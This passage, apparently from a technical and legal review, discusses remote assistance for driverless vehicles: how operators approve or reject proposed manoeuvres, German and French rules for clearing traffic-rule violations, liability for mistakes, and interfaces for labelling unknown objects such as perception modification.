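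The other replies describe a range of arrangements. The table leaves out each vehicle's own checks before it acts on an answer.

| Company | What the operator can do | What remains if guidance is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's choice or suggest one | No remote driving |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop | Staff may go to the vehicle |
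| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Specially trained staff could prompt a stopped vehicle to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph; not used outside training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No remote driving |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No direct driving |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No remote driving |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, or nudge the vehicle a short distance | Direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort |

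Nuro's "structured input" could cover anything from a yes to a drawn path, so its reply says little about the operator's actual task.

Motional says that path plans reviewed by people can also become training data, which should reduce the need for assistance. This is a good use of operators' experience as long as they review the plans carefully. If they routinely approved mediocre plans, the vehicles could learn to produce more of them.

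### Making the decision

Waymo and May Mobility both treat their internal procedures as confidential, so outsiders cannot see which questions their operators work through. A sensible order is to start with the facts on which the proposal depends:

1. **Is the vehicle's reading of the scene right?** To tell a parked van from one in a queue, the operator should check whether its brake lights are on, whether somebody is at the wheel and whether there is a traffic light further ahead.
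2. **Is the manoeuvre safe and lawful?** The ADS will watch for a gap, so the operator can concentrate on things that software may misunderstand, such as a police officer's gesture or a delivery worker about to step out. If the manoeuvre breaks a traffic rule, the operator also needs the authority to permit it.
3. **Would waiting be better?** If the van's driver is closing the rear doors, half a minute's patience may make overtaking unnecessary. Waiting is easy to forget, because the vehicle is already doing it and may not list it as a proposal.
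4. **Is there an option that is not on the list?** The shuttle might reverse a little, take another street or let its passengers out where it is.

The operator needs to answer the fourth question before approving any proposal, even one that has passed the first three, because a manoeuvre can be safe and lawful but still worse than an alternative the software did not consider.

### A narrow passage

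Suppose parked cars have narrowed a street to a single lane for 40 metres. The shuttle has stopped at one end and an oncoming car at the other, and no sign gives either priority. The operator's screen offers "wait", "proceed" and "reroute", with a note that rerouting adds six minutes.

An operator who chooses "Proceed" is assuming that the oncoming car is giving way. The operator zooms in and sees a driver at the wheel, who flashes the headlights. That could mean "after you" or "I'm coming through", so the operator still can't tell whether the driver is giving way. If the driver then waves the shuttle on and keeps the car still, the assumption seems much more likely to be right.

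The operator also has to consider who else might enter the passage. At 10 kilometres per hour, the shuttle needs about 14 seconds to get through, and in that time a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers about 120 metres. The operator therefore needs to know what is happening well beyond the stopped car, which the shuttle's cameras may not show.

"Wait" is a good first answer, because the oncoming driver may come through, but it won't resolve the situation if each side keeps waiting for the other. "Reroute" becomes attractive if a long queue is forming behind the oncoming car, since those drivers may all follow it into the passage. A fourth option may be for the shuttle to back into a space a few metres behind it, if there is one, and let the oncoming traffic past. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar case, in which a vehicle backs up to make room before the agent suggests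 that it rejoin the road.

A wrong yes could leave the two vehicles facing each other in the passage, so that one has to reverse. At worst, the shuttle could hit a cyclist coming out from behind the other car, although the ADS should brake for a cyclist it detects. A wrong no delays the passengers and keeps the street blocked. That is usually much less serious, but not if an ambulance is stuck behind the shuttle.

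How certain the operator should be before approving depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that proceeding is a mistake, *Y* the harm from a wrong yes and *N* the harm from a wrong no. Approving has the lower expected harm when *pY* < (1 − *p*)*N*, which is the same as *p* < *N*/(*N* + *Y*). If a wrong yes is 99 times as harmful as a wrong no, the operator should approve only when the chance of a mistake is below 1%. Nobody in a control room can work with exact values, but it is useful to know what raises or lowers the certainty required. An ambulance behind the shuttle raises *N* and justifies approving with somewhat less certainty, while children leaving a school beside the passage raise *Y*, so the operator should be more certain.

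The way companies assess their operators can shift this threshold. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and Motional measures successful completion and the time taken to resolve a request. Time pressure favours quickly approving whatever is proposed. But Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which could encourage unnecessary rejections unless those count as mistakes too. Waymo does not say whether they do. Unnecessary rejections would also be harder to spot, because a needless wait leaves no damage to investigate.

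### After a rejection

Rejecting a proposal prevents a bad manoeuvre but does not get the vehicle moving. The system could then propose another. Majstorović and Diermeyer's software searches again after an invalid answer, but their algorithm has no separate step for an operator who dislikes every candidate, and no way to record why. If the map has not changed, the same search will tend to produce the same paths.

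In the Waymo patent application, the operator can correct or suppress the vehicle's prediction of what another road user will do, and the computer can then produce new paths. In the junction example, telling the system that the broken-down car will not move could be more helpful than rejecting one path after another.

An operator may also be able to suggest a different path, as Motional's agents can. Participants in Tener and Lanir's 2024 study mentioned a path-plotting tool 17 times. An expert in the later prototype study objected that a plotted path is "something static in a dynamic world". The objection matters less for a path round a fallen tree than for one through moving traffic.

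If the operator decides to wait, Tener and Lanir suggest that the wait end either after a preset time or when the operator chooses. A preset time seems safer in a busy control centre, because the request then comes back even if the operator has moved on to another vehicle.

Some problems need someone other than the agent handling them. One participant in the 2024 follow-up wanted a way to pass on a case she could not solve. Waymo has an Event Response Team for its most complex tasks, and Motional keeps supervisors on site for agents to turn to. The last resort is to send somebody to the vehicle, which may block the road until they arrive. Tesla gives this delay as a reason for allowing limited remote driving.

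### Does the list steer the operator?

The main objection to proposals is that an operator may accept a bad option they would never have thought of themselves. The designs do make some answers easier to choose than others. Majstorović and Diermeyer highlight one path, the Waymo application colours paths by confidence, and Tener and Lanir's prototype puts the suggested commands in front of the rest.

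A little evidence suggests that people overlook options a list does not show. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people guided simulated vehicles through road works, in some trials by choosing among suggested paths. Holding down the shift key brought up three reverse paths. Afterwards, one participant proposed adding an option to drive backwards, although the interface already had one.

Tener and Lanir's participants were more critical. Four of the 14 people who tried the 2025 prototype were reluctant to use the suggested U-turn at the busy junction, and another said that a system offering to reroute there was badly designed. This shows that experienced operators can reject a poor suggestion. However, they were commenting on an interface in sessions averaging 90 minutes, with no real vehicle waiting. An operator handling the twentieth similar request of a shift may look less closely. The study did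 not measure how often people accept bad proposals, which would require mixing some in with good ones.

Operators also make mistakes without a list, which is the best reply to the objection that a list steers their choices. They may settle on the first idea that comes to mind or ask for something the vehicle cannot do. Designers can reduce a list's influence by always including "wait" and "none of these", and by not selecting an answer in advance. They can also show the assumption behind each proposal. It should appear on the video image, because three participants in the Tener and Lanir study warned that operators might miss information at the edge of the screen.

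These measures should work well when the list contains a good option but the software has highlighted the wrong one. They help much less when every option is based on the same misreading of the scene. If the van is the last vehicle in a queue, passing it closely, passing it with more room and passing it after the next oncoming car are all wrong. A longer list might look more thorough, but it wouldn't correct the mistake, so the operator needs a way to tell the shuttle that the van is not parked.

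## Clearing a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule

When a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line, the ADS may be able to plan the manoeuvre, but it needs an operator's permission to carry it out and would still need that permission with better cameras or software.

A human driver in the same position would probably wait a moment, check the road ahead and cross the line. German law lets software plan this manoeuvre, but only a person may approve it. Legislators could instead write an exception into the traffic rules, for instance by letting any vehicle cross a solid line at walking pace to pass a stationary obstacle. An ADS could then cross without a person's approval. But if it misclassified a queue as a breakdown, it would enter the oncoming lane without a person having checked the situation.

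### The German procedure

The most detailed rules are in sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The German parliament added these sections in 2021. They call the operator the "technical supervision", which must be a natural person who can clear manoeuvres and deactivate the ADS. BASt's *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), from Germany's federal highway research institute, equates this person's task with remote assistance. The procedure has four steps:

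1. **The vehicle stops.** If it could continue only by violating traffic law, the ADS must bring it to a minimal risk condition in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on.
2. **The vehicle proposes.** It must suggest possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge the situation.
3. **The supervisor assesses.** The supervisor must clear a manoeuvre once the vehicle has indicated it, the data allow a judgement, and carrying it out would not endanger road safety.
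4. **The vehicle checks.** It carries out the manoeuvre, or refuses if doing so would endanger people.

The condition about data protects the supervisor, who has no duty to clear any manoeuvre if the lorry hides the oncoming lane from every camera. The Act requires the supervisor to deactivate the ADS "without delay" when the vehicle signals the need, but does not use those words for clearance.

The first step also applies only when the vehicle has no lawful way to continue. In the Library of Congress's English summary (2021), the vehicle must stop "if travel can be continued only by violating road traffic law". If the shuttle can lawfully take a side street, it has no reason to request clearance. A supervisor who notices the side street on the map should therefore reject the proposal, even if crossing the line would be safe.

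The Act's duty to refuse applies to manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies. A 2022 ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, extends it to manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes itself. It also leaves the ADS responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre safely, or not carrying it out, depending on the traffic at the scene. Clearance therefore lifts only the traffic rule. However, the vehicle's check does not protect against a danger the vehicle has failed to recognise.

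Sections 1d to 1l do not state outright that a cleared violation is lawful, but they imply it, since the procedure would otherwise be useless. They also do not list the rules that a supervisor may set aside. This is a bigger problem, because the same conditions apply to crossing a solid line, driving along a pavement and passing a red light. Unless the employer has set narrower limits, supervisors have to work out for themselves that these requests are very different.

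The Road Traffic Act separately allows the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre if the ADS cannot cope for some other reason. The vehicle then carries it out by itself. In *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023) call clearing a proposed manoeuvre "release" and specifying one "indirect control". They place release at the lowest level of control over the vehicle, and would use indirect control when none of the vehicle's proposals is suitable. The supervisor then has to think of the manoeuvre as well as judge it.

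Clearance also involves more work than a click. Whenever a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay. Before ending that condition, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the ordinance requires that it be removed from the road promptly and allows the investigation to follow. Followed strictly, these steps would take much longer than the few seconds Waymo reports for its own requests. Schwindt and colleagues recommend automating most of the documentation, which would help, but the supervisor would still have to decide whether stopping was necessary.

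There is probably little experience of how well this works. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom complains that Germany's move from testing to regular operation has stalled. Bitkom has an interest in saying so, because it wants rules that are easier and cheaper to follow. Test vehicles cannot provide the missing experience, because the Act normally requires a technical supervisor to be on the spot and watch them constantly, and someone beside the vehicle has a much better view than someone in a control centre.

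### Acknowledging a manoeuvre in France

French law uses the broader term "remote intervention". The French Ministry for Transportation's non-binding paper *Automated road transport systems* (2024) quotes the definition from a 2021 decree. Under this definition, the operator may activate or deactivate the system, give instructions to perform, modify or interrupt a manoeuvre, and "acknowledge maneuvers proposed by the system". The operator may also choose or change a route or the passengers' stops.

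The ministry distinguishes an instruction from a pure command. The system must take an instruction into account while keeping people safe, and it remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre. The same applies when an operator acknowledges one of its proposals. This is close to the German division of work, but the ministry's definition covers any proposed manoeuvre, whether or not it breaks a traffic rule. An operator could acknowledge a lawful lane change in the same way as an illegal crossing of a solid line, although the illegal crossing needs much more thought.

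The paper also summarises Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Under this regulation, a remote intervention operator may not drive the vehicle. The regulation also requires that a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after an operator or the vehicle's own checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop is no longer present. This safety requirement suits a sensor that has recovered, but it is hard to apply to clearance, because the lorry is still there when the shuttle sets off. One way round this is to treat the missing permission as the cause of the stop, since the operator's clearance supplies it.

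The question also matters in Germany, because the Road Traffic Act now accepts a European approval in place of a national operating permit. A vehicle approved this way must still meet the German requirements for proposals and clearance.

### Who may give clearance

Germany sets an unusually high bar. Under the ordinance, a technical supervisor needs:

- a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
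- training by the vehicle's manufacturer
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows reliability, which more than three penalty points rule out

The supervisor may use assistants if the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, consents. Assistants need at least three years' experience in transport or with motor vehicles, and yearly training by the manufacturer that ends with a practical test, including simulated breakdowns. Those who clear manoeuvres also need the right driving licence. A former bus driver working for an engineer may therefore answer the shuttle's request. The ordinance describes assistants as helping to fulfil the supervisor's duties, so those duties seem to stay with the engineer, even if the engineer never saw the request.

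An engineering degree helps assistants find out why a vehicle has stopped, but their experience and yearly practical test seem more relevant to judging whether a delivery driver is about to step out from behind a van.

Schwindt and colleagues suggest that operators could work for a service provider that several fleets call on when needed. The German rules would make this expensive, because each operator would need training from the manufacturer of every vehicle type they handled.

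In France, only an authorised person with a driving licence for the category of vehicle may intervene remotely. A decree of August 2022 separates the operators who carry out the interventions from the supervisors who check that they follow the procedures. The French Ministry for Transportation notes that remote staff may also perform safety tasks that do not count as remote intervention. Those staff still need authorisation under the system's safety management, but not necessarily the same authorisation as for remote intervention.

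Both countries require a matching driving licence, which is a minimum for someone who decides whether a vehicle may break a traffic rule. In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo's overseas operators, about half of its remote assistance workforce, must hold a local licence but need not hold an American one. The office objects that traffic rules differ between countries. This objection is strong when an operator has to judge a right of way or an exception to a rule, but weak when the operator has to decide whether an object is an empty bag. Even an American licence shows only that its holder once passed a test on ordinary rules, so a test on the exceptions that operators face would be a better safeguard.

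### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main duties on organisations. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operating company must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act has no equivalent of the German clearance procedure. It leaves the requirements for operating licences to regulations, which could set qualifications for control-centre staff, but its basic design makes a company responsible for those staff.

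The American inquiry, by contrast, found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey's office describes a "patchwork of safety practices", with companies setting their own rules on qualifications and response times. States fill part of this gap by deciding who answers for a driverless vehicle's traffic violations. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of the ADS as the vehicle's operator for this purpose. A 2024 California law lets police send the manufacturer a notice of a violation, starting in July 2026.

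These state laws establish who is responsible for a violation, but provide no procedure for permitting one beforehand. An American operator may be able to approve a path across a solid line because the company's software offers it, even though the state has not recognised that approval as a clearance. The company must therefore decide for itself when an exception is lawful.

### Who pays for a mistake

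Suppose the shuttle crosses the line with clearance and hits an oncoming motorcyclist. Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable for injuries that the vehicle causes in operation, and the motorcyclist does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The keeper must have insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. The supervisor can be personally liable for carelessness under general law, and the manufacturer can be liable for a defective product.

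The duties in the Act and the ordinance help to establish who did something wrong. The keeper must ensure that a qualified person performs the supervision, and must provide suitable rooms and computer systems. Clearance must be possible at all times in the approved operating area, and the authority must withdraw its approval if the keeper can no longer guarantee this. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, demonstrate a sufficiently secure radio connection and formally declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements. The ordinance provides fines for some offences, but not for a wrong clearance.

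The motorcyclist can also demand data from the keeper if the data are necessary for the claim. Keepers must store the number and times of clearances, the vehicle's speed and position, the delay and capacity of the connection, and any commands sent to the vehicle. These records would show when the clearance arrived and how fast the shuttle was moving. The list does not include the video on the supervisor's screen, although that is the best evidence of whether the supervisor decided carelessly or had no chance to decide well.

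### Dividing the responsibility

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a presentation on the German rules, describes the technical supervision as no substitute for a driver. A driver who crosses a solid line has seen the approach, chooses when to cross and can brake. The supervisor comes to the scene late and lets the ADS decide when to set off, so it would be unfair to hold the supervisor responsible for the whole manoeuvre.

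It is fairer to hold supervisors responsible for what they could see and decide. If the video clearly shows a row of vehicles waiting at a red light and the supervisor clears the overtaking anyway, the mistake is theirs. Looking for only five seconds is no excuse if they were free to look for thirty. But if a cyclist rides into the path after the clearance and the shuttle fails to brake, the supervisor could have done nothing about it. It is harder to judge a supervisor who looked for only five seconds because six other vehicles were waiting for assistance.

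The case for a personal duty is that the operator is the only person who considers this violation on this particular street. A duty also gives operators a reason to resist an employer who wants faster answers, and the German condition about sufficient data gives them a legal ground for doing so. But if rejecting a proposal damages their performance figures, the duty adds to the pressure on them without giving them more control.

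A company has that control because it decides how many operators are on shift, how long they may take and which violations they may clear. It also earns money from the trips and can pay compensation, which an individual operator usually cannot. However, a bus company that buys driverless shuttles may know very little about how their software produces a proposal. If the bus company had to bear every loss alone, the manufacturer would have less reason to correct a misleading screen.

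The manufacturer decides which questions and images the vehicle sends to the operator, and when the vehicle refuses to make an exception. The manufacturer can also spot a mistake that operators in several cities keep making, and change the question. The European approval process already requires an assessment of remote operators' errors and misunderstandings, so a manufacturer cannot treat them as unforeseeable. But a manufacturer that was liable for everything might program its vehicles to refuse almost every exception, leaving passengers stuck behind lorries.

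Manufacturers could also use clearance to shift blame to operators. A manufacturer unsure of its software could have the vehicle request permission in every doubtful case and, after a crash, point to the operator's answer.

The most sensible arrangement is for the company to compensate the victim first, then recover its costs from the manufacturer if the vehicle or its screen was at fault. Operators should pay personally only for serious carelessness. German civil liability comes fairly close to this because the vehicle's keeper is liable and insurance is compulsory. But a supervisor who negligently causes an injury could be prosecuted, and insurance cannot take over a criminal penalty. Supervisors, as well as victims, therefore have a strong interest in having the video kept.

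Some violations never go through a clearance procedure, because the vehicle can request an exception only if it detects that a rule applies. Waymo's school bus incident, which Markey's office cites, may have been one of them. An operator can also allow a violation without realising that a rule applies, for example by describing a queue as a row of parked cars or a valid stop sign as irrelevant.

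## Telling the vehicle what an unknown object is

A plastic bag blows onto the street and the shuttle stops in front of it. No traffic rule requires the shuttle to wait, and it does not need a different manoeuvre. Its planning software is working properly but has wrong information about the road, so the operator only has to correct that information.

Labelling an unknown object can be more dangerous than approving a manoeuvre, even though the operator does not choose where the vehicle goes. A shuttle with approval to overtake still brakes for any obstacle it detects, but it may no longer treat an object as an obstacle once an operator has labelled it as free space.

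### Why a vehicle stops for something harmless

Detection software gives each possible object a confidence score, and its designers set a threshold above which the vehicle must react. Suppose a stray reflection from a wet road scores 0.4, and a child half hidden behind a parked car scores 0.35. Any threshold low enough to detect the child also makes the vehicle stop for the reflection. Feiler and Diermeyer (2021), in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, conclude that false detections will persist, because overlooking a real object could cause a crash. Combining several sensors or filtering out radar reflections makes false detections rarer but does not eliminate them.

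The vehicle may also detect a real object but be unable to identify it. Feiler and Diermeyer's examples include lost cargo, packaging, small branches and steam rising from a drain. These are harder for the operator than false detections, where the video usually shows nothing. The operator can see a cardboard box, for example, but has to judge whether it is empty.

Such gaps arise partly because developers train detectors on a short list of categories. Feiler (2022), in *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, notes that the widely used KITTI benchmark covered only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A dataset designed for variety had ten categories, still very few for a city street. At KITTI's middle difficulty level, the best detectors of the time scored 96.2% for cars but only 80.8% for pedestrians, on a measure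 that penalises both missed objects and false detections.

Detectors have improved since then, but the problem remains. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) presents a method that re-examines the parts of a scene that matter to the vehicle's next action. In one example from recorded traffic, the software had drawn a single oversized box around several distant vehicles and braked hard for it. The re-examination replaced it with a box for each vehicle, which made the braking unnecessary. Checks like this could spare operators some requests, though they help less with objects the detector was never trained to recognise.

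Estimates of how often perception causes disengagements, in which the automation is switched off, vary widely. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of Californian test reports from December 2020 to November 2021 that attributed 708 of 2,629 disengagements to object detection. Feiler compares older analyses in which perception's share ranges from 12% to about 44%. The highest figure comes from researchers who traced some apparent planning errors to perception. None of these figures measures how often a driverless fleet would request a label, but they suggest that correcting the vehicle's perception would solve many problems.

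### Perception modification, step by step

Feiler and Diermeyer let the operator correct the vehicle's judgement of which space is free. They reason that a planner normally searches all the free space, so if it cannot find a path that exists, the vehicle has probably misjudged which space is free. Drawing a path for the vehicle would leave that mistake uncorrected. This reasoning doesn't cover a planner that rejects a path because of a solid line.

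The operator works with two versions of the vehicle's picture. One is a list of detected objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The other is an occupancy grid, a map of small squares that the software marks as free or occupied. The correction proceeds as follows:

1. The vehicle sends its object list and grid, along with video, its intended route and its current planned path.
2. The operator compares the video with the detections, which the screen shows as three-dimensional shapes.
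3. The operator clicks on the ground around the mistaken detection to mark an area as drivable.
4. The software finds the detections inside that area and tags them as "ignored".
5. In "planning mode", the ordinary planner calculates a new path and the screen displays it, but the vehicle does not move.
6. If the path looks right, the operator switches to "driving mode" and the vehicle sets off.

The preview in the fifth step is the best feature of the design. An operator who has marked too large an area may notice that the new path runs through something the vehicle should avoid. But the preview shows only where the vehicle would go, so the operator cannot tell from it that the supposed bag is a sack of cement.

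Feiler and Diermeyer tested the concept in a simulator with five cases. In three, the false detection was in the object list, the grid, or both. In a harder case, the grid contained a false obstacle one metre in front of a real one. In the last, the detection was correct and the vehicle was right to stop. They report that operators could free the vehicle when the stop was unnecessary and recognised the stops that were justified. The tests show that the software works, but Feiler and Diermeyer give no error rates. The simulated planner could also only drive straight ahead or slow down, so they did not test whether correcting the detections leads to a sensible path around an obstacle.

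An operator has to recognise that a detection is wrong before correcting it. The display in *TUM Teleoperation* (Kerbl, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) can help by drawing boxes, coloured by object type, around detected objects on the same map as the points measured by lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser light. A box with no points inside it may be a false detection. But steam can also produce points, so the operator still needs the video.

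Displaying the detections does not guarantee that people understand them. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt et al., 2025) reports an online study in which participants saw boxes around detected objects, saliency maps (which highlight the image regions that matter to the detector), or both. The type of display made no difference to how well participants understood the vehicle or could predict what it would do. A more elaborate display may therefore not help an operator judge a doubtful object, though the study doesn't show that boxes are useless, because it only compared the displays with one another.

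### When the marked area changes

Suppose the operator marks the ground around the bag, and a gust then carries the bag two metres. The detection is outside the marked area, so the vehicle stops again and the operator has to repeat the work. This is annoying but safe. It is much worse if a child runs into the marked area chasing the bag, because a vehicle that literally followed a rule to ignore detections there would ignore the child too.

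Feiler and Diermeyer therefore require the operator to watch the area and withdraw the marking as soon as it is no longer drivable. They also recommend a speed limit to allow time for this. A rough calculation shows how much the speed matters. Before it comes to a standstill, the vehicle covers a distance of

*d = v · (r + l) + v² / 2a*

where *v* is its speed, *r* the operator's reaction time, *l* the delay over the network in both directions and *a* the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a delay of 0.3 seconds and moderate braking at 3 m/s², the vehicle needs about 6 metres at 10 kilometres per hour and about 27 metres at 30. Even the shorter distance is too long if the child appears directly in front of the bumper.

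This duty also undermines much of the case for remote assistance. An operator who must be ready to stop the vehicle at any moment is doing part of a remote driver's job and has no time for other requests. Brecht and colleagues held a workshop in which eight experts compared six ways of helping a vehicle remotely. The experts expected perception modification to take the least time, partly because they assumed the operator could disconnect after answering. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the operator must keep watching, and that the answer affects the ratings. If Feiler and Diermeyer's requirement applies, perception modification is less efficient than the experts assumed.

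Attaching the label to the bag itself would avoid some of this. The software would track the bag and ignore only that object. A child entering the same space would count as a new object, and the vehicle would brake. But tracking software can confuse objects that pass close to each other. If a small dog runs past the bag, the software could move the label to the dog.

If the marked area extends a metre too far, it may include a real obstacle behind the object, as could have happened in the fourth simulated case. The object may also hide that obstacle from the cameras. Feiler and Diermeyer make the operator responsible for recognising when a blind spot or a hidden area rules out this method. This is demanding, because the operator has to recognise that there may be an obstacle the cameras do not show.

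An area marked on the ground also has no height, so the operator cannot use it to show that the road under an overhanging branch is clear up to 2.5 metres. A car could fit under the branch, but a 2.8-metre-tall shuttle could not. The operator would need to see the branch's measured height on the screen, or have a label that removes only the leaves and twigs the vehicle can safely brush against.

Some situations have no object to correct. Across five scenes, the experts ranked perception modification first for a false detection in a one-way street, but last for unmapped road works and for a left turn through busy traffic. Half of them thought it could not solve the left turn, because it was unclear which part of the vehicle's perception was wrong.

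The method also requires software with separate perception and planning modules. Some newer systems instead use a single network to turn sensor data into driving decisions. These systems may have no object list for an operator to edit, and Brecht and colleagues expect that they may need other forms of assistance.

### Labels and what they change

Majstorović and colleagues describe operators making corrections by classing an area as either free space or an obstacle. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used three labels: "free", "static object" and "dynamic object". Their 18 participants watched videos of six traffic situations and saw the obstacle as a blue rectangle on a simplified map. They chose a label with a touch pen and found this less demanding than drawing a path or setting waypoints.

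The prototype was a set of clickable screens that weren't connected to a vehicle, so the labels had no effect on driving. Nick and colleagues measured time, workload, usability and where people looked, but did not report whether the labels were correct. In a working system, each label would change the planner's assumptions, as would the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is the van parked?"

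| Operator's answer | What the planner can assume | Possible result if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Free" | The path may go through this space | The vehicle hits an obstacle |
| "Static object" | The object stays where it is, so the vehicle can pass it | The object moves into the vehicle's path |
| "Dynamic object" | The object may move, so the vehicle should wait or keep its distance | The vehicle waits for something that will never move |
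| "Yes, the van is parked" | The van will not drive off, so waiting behind it is pointless | The vehicle overtakes a queue |

"Static object" is the most ambiguous of these labels. An operator could reasonably apply it to the last van in a queue at a red light, because the van is standing still. But the planner's decision depends on whether the van will stay there, so "Is the van parked?" is a better question. The possible answers should include "can't tell", because an operator who has to choose between yes and no will sometimes guess.

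The experts in Munich considered a closely related scene, in which an automated vehicle had stopped to give way to a badly parked car at the entry to a junction. The vehicle would have waited indefinitely. The experts ranked perception modification first, although the vehicle had detected the car correctly but misread what it was going to do.

Correcting a prediction can be riskier than correcting a position. Feiler describes a Zoox patent in which a person is changing a tyre at the edge of the road. The vehicle predicts that the person might walk into its lane, so it does not move. The operator can replace the person with a static area, which makes the vehicle disregard the predicted movement. The operator can also allow it to use the neighbouring lane. The person will probably stay beside the wheel, but might step back to fetch a tool. A label such as "person working at the roadside" would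 be better if it let the vehicle pass slowly and with plenty of room while still watching for movement.

That is a good argument for finer classes, but only where the vehicle treats them differently. Asking an operator to distinguish a plastic bag from a paper bag takes time and doesn't change what the vehicle does. "Branch", however, is too broad, because it includes both twigs and limbs that could damage the vehicle. For things lying on the road, it would be more useful to ask whether the vehicle can drive over them than what they are.

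An operator might also correct the map, the drivable space or the predicted movement of other road users. Brecht and colleagues leave open which corrections would be most useful. *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026) has since extended the idea with a proof of concept. Corrections to a map can affect more than one vehicle. In another use that Feiler takes from the Zoox patent, an operator marks a section of road as impassable, and any vehicle whose route includes it is automatically rerouted. The vehicles then don't each have to stop at the same fallen tree, but a mistaken marking could send a whole fleet on a detour.

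### Selecting an object by looking at it

Before classifying an object, the operator has to indicate which one they mean. In *Gaze Based Interaction for Object Classification in Reconnaissance Missions*, Wasser, Bloch and colleagues (2021) developed a way to do this with the eyes. Their system was for military reconnaissance, in which an operator explores an area with a robotic ground vehicle and classifies objects that the vehicle's software has detected. Two of them, Joscha Wasser and Frank Flemisch, later co-wrote the proposal for a control centre based on manoeuvres.

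The operator sits in front of three screens, each with an eye tracker, and holds a gamepad. Symbols on the video mark the detected objects. The operator preselects a symbol by looking at it, then classifies the object with the gamepad. If several symbols overlap, the operator can adjust the selection by hand. *Blicksteuerung mit unbemannten Plattformen*, an account by Fraunhofer FKIE, the German research institute where the team worked, describes a later prototype that added speech. The operator still selects an object by looking at it but names its class aloud, which allows more than the four classes available before.

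Wasser and colleagues call the results of a first exploratory study encouraging. People understood the system easily, and Fraunhofer FKIE adds that all of them were surprised by how accurately it followed their gaze. These are impressions, and no error rates were published. The institute planned to measure performance and errors in a later phase, and to examine whether speech makes the system easier to use or more prone to mistakes. Wasser and colleagues also wanted to test more complex scenes.

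Separating selection from classification would be useful on roads too. People often look at an object without wanting to act on it, so a vehicle should never change its model of the road because of a glance. Fraunhofer FKIE makes a similar point about military use, where the reliability of the interaction has to match the seriousness of the action. The manual adjustment would help at a crowded junction, where a pedestrian's symbol may partly cover a cyclist's.

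Much of the benefit would not carry over, however. A reconnaissance operator may have many objects to classify, but an operator helping a stopped shuttle usually has only one, which the screen can highlight in advance, so selecting it by gaze would save little time. An object that the software has failed to detect has no symbol, so the operator cannot use the system to select it. A wrong label can also change a road vehicle's path within seconds, whereas in reconnaissance it gives people false information, which may have serious consequences later.

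### Two ways to be wrong

An operator can wrongly label a real obstacle as free or a harmless object as an obstacle. As with wrongly approving or rejecting a proposal, the first error is usually more serious, but the second is not always safe. If the operator labels a harmless bag as a static object, the shuttle may request clearance to drive round it in the oncoming lane, exposing everyone to a danger that driving over the bag would have avoided.

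A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of an operator because the two kinds of error have such different consequences. Suppose that 1,000 requests concern 980 harmless objects and 20 real obstacles. An operator who answers "free" every time is right in 98% of cases but misses every obstacle. Another operator recognises all 20 obstacles but also holds the vehicle back for 50 harmless objects. That operator is right in only 95% of cases but is far safer. A company should therefore measure the two error rates separately and include many more real obstacles in training than operators would meet in ordinary work.

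The experts in Munich judged a mistaken input to be less risky in perception modification than in any form of remote driving. But they ranked perception modification behind two other kinds of remote assistance, waypoint guidance and collaborative planning. They also ranked it last of the six concepts for controllability, meaning how well an operator can judge a critical situation and respond to it. They considered remote assistance in general less controllable partly because operators cannot easily change an answer after sending it.

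Changing an object's label can remove a protection that choosing a path leaves in place. If an operator picks a path that runs into a box, the box stays in the vehicle's object list and the vehicle can still avoid hitting it. If the operator labels the box as free, the planner no longer treats it as an obstacle. In Feiler and Diermeyer's simulator, the module that slows the vehicle before a collision uses the same modified data, so it would not catch a wrong label.

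Fong's robot required a more reliable user for switching off its safeguards than for driving through an obstacle. Marking an obstacle on a road as free switches off the vehicle's safeguards within a small area and lets it drive through, so this action should have the stricter requirement.

### Keeping a wrong label from doing harm

Limiting the marked area is the simplest protection, and Feiler and Diermeyer's design already does this. The vehicle still reacts to everything it detects outside that area. The limit offers no protection inside it, so the area should be as small as possible, and the software should warn the operator if it contains more than one detection.

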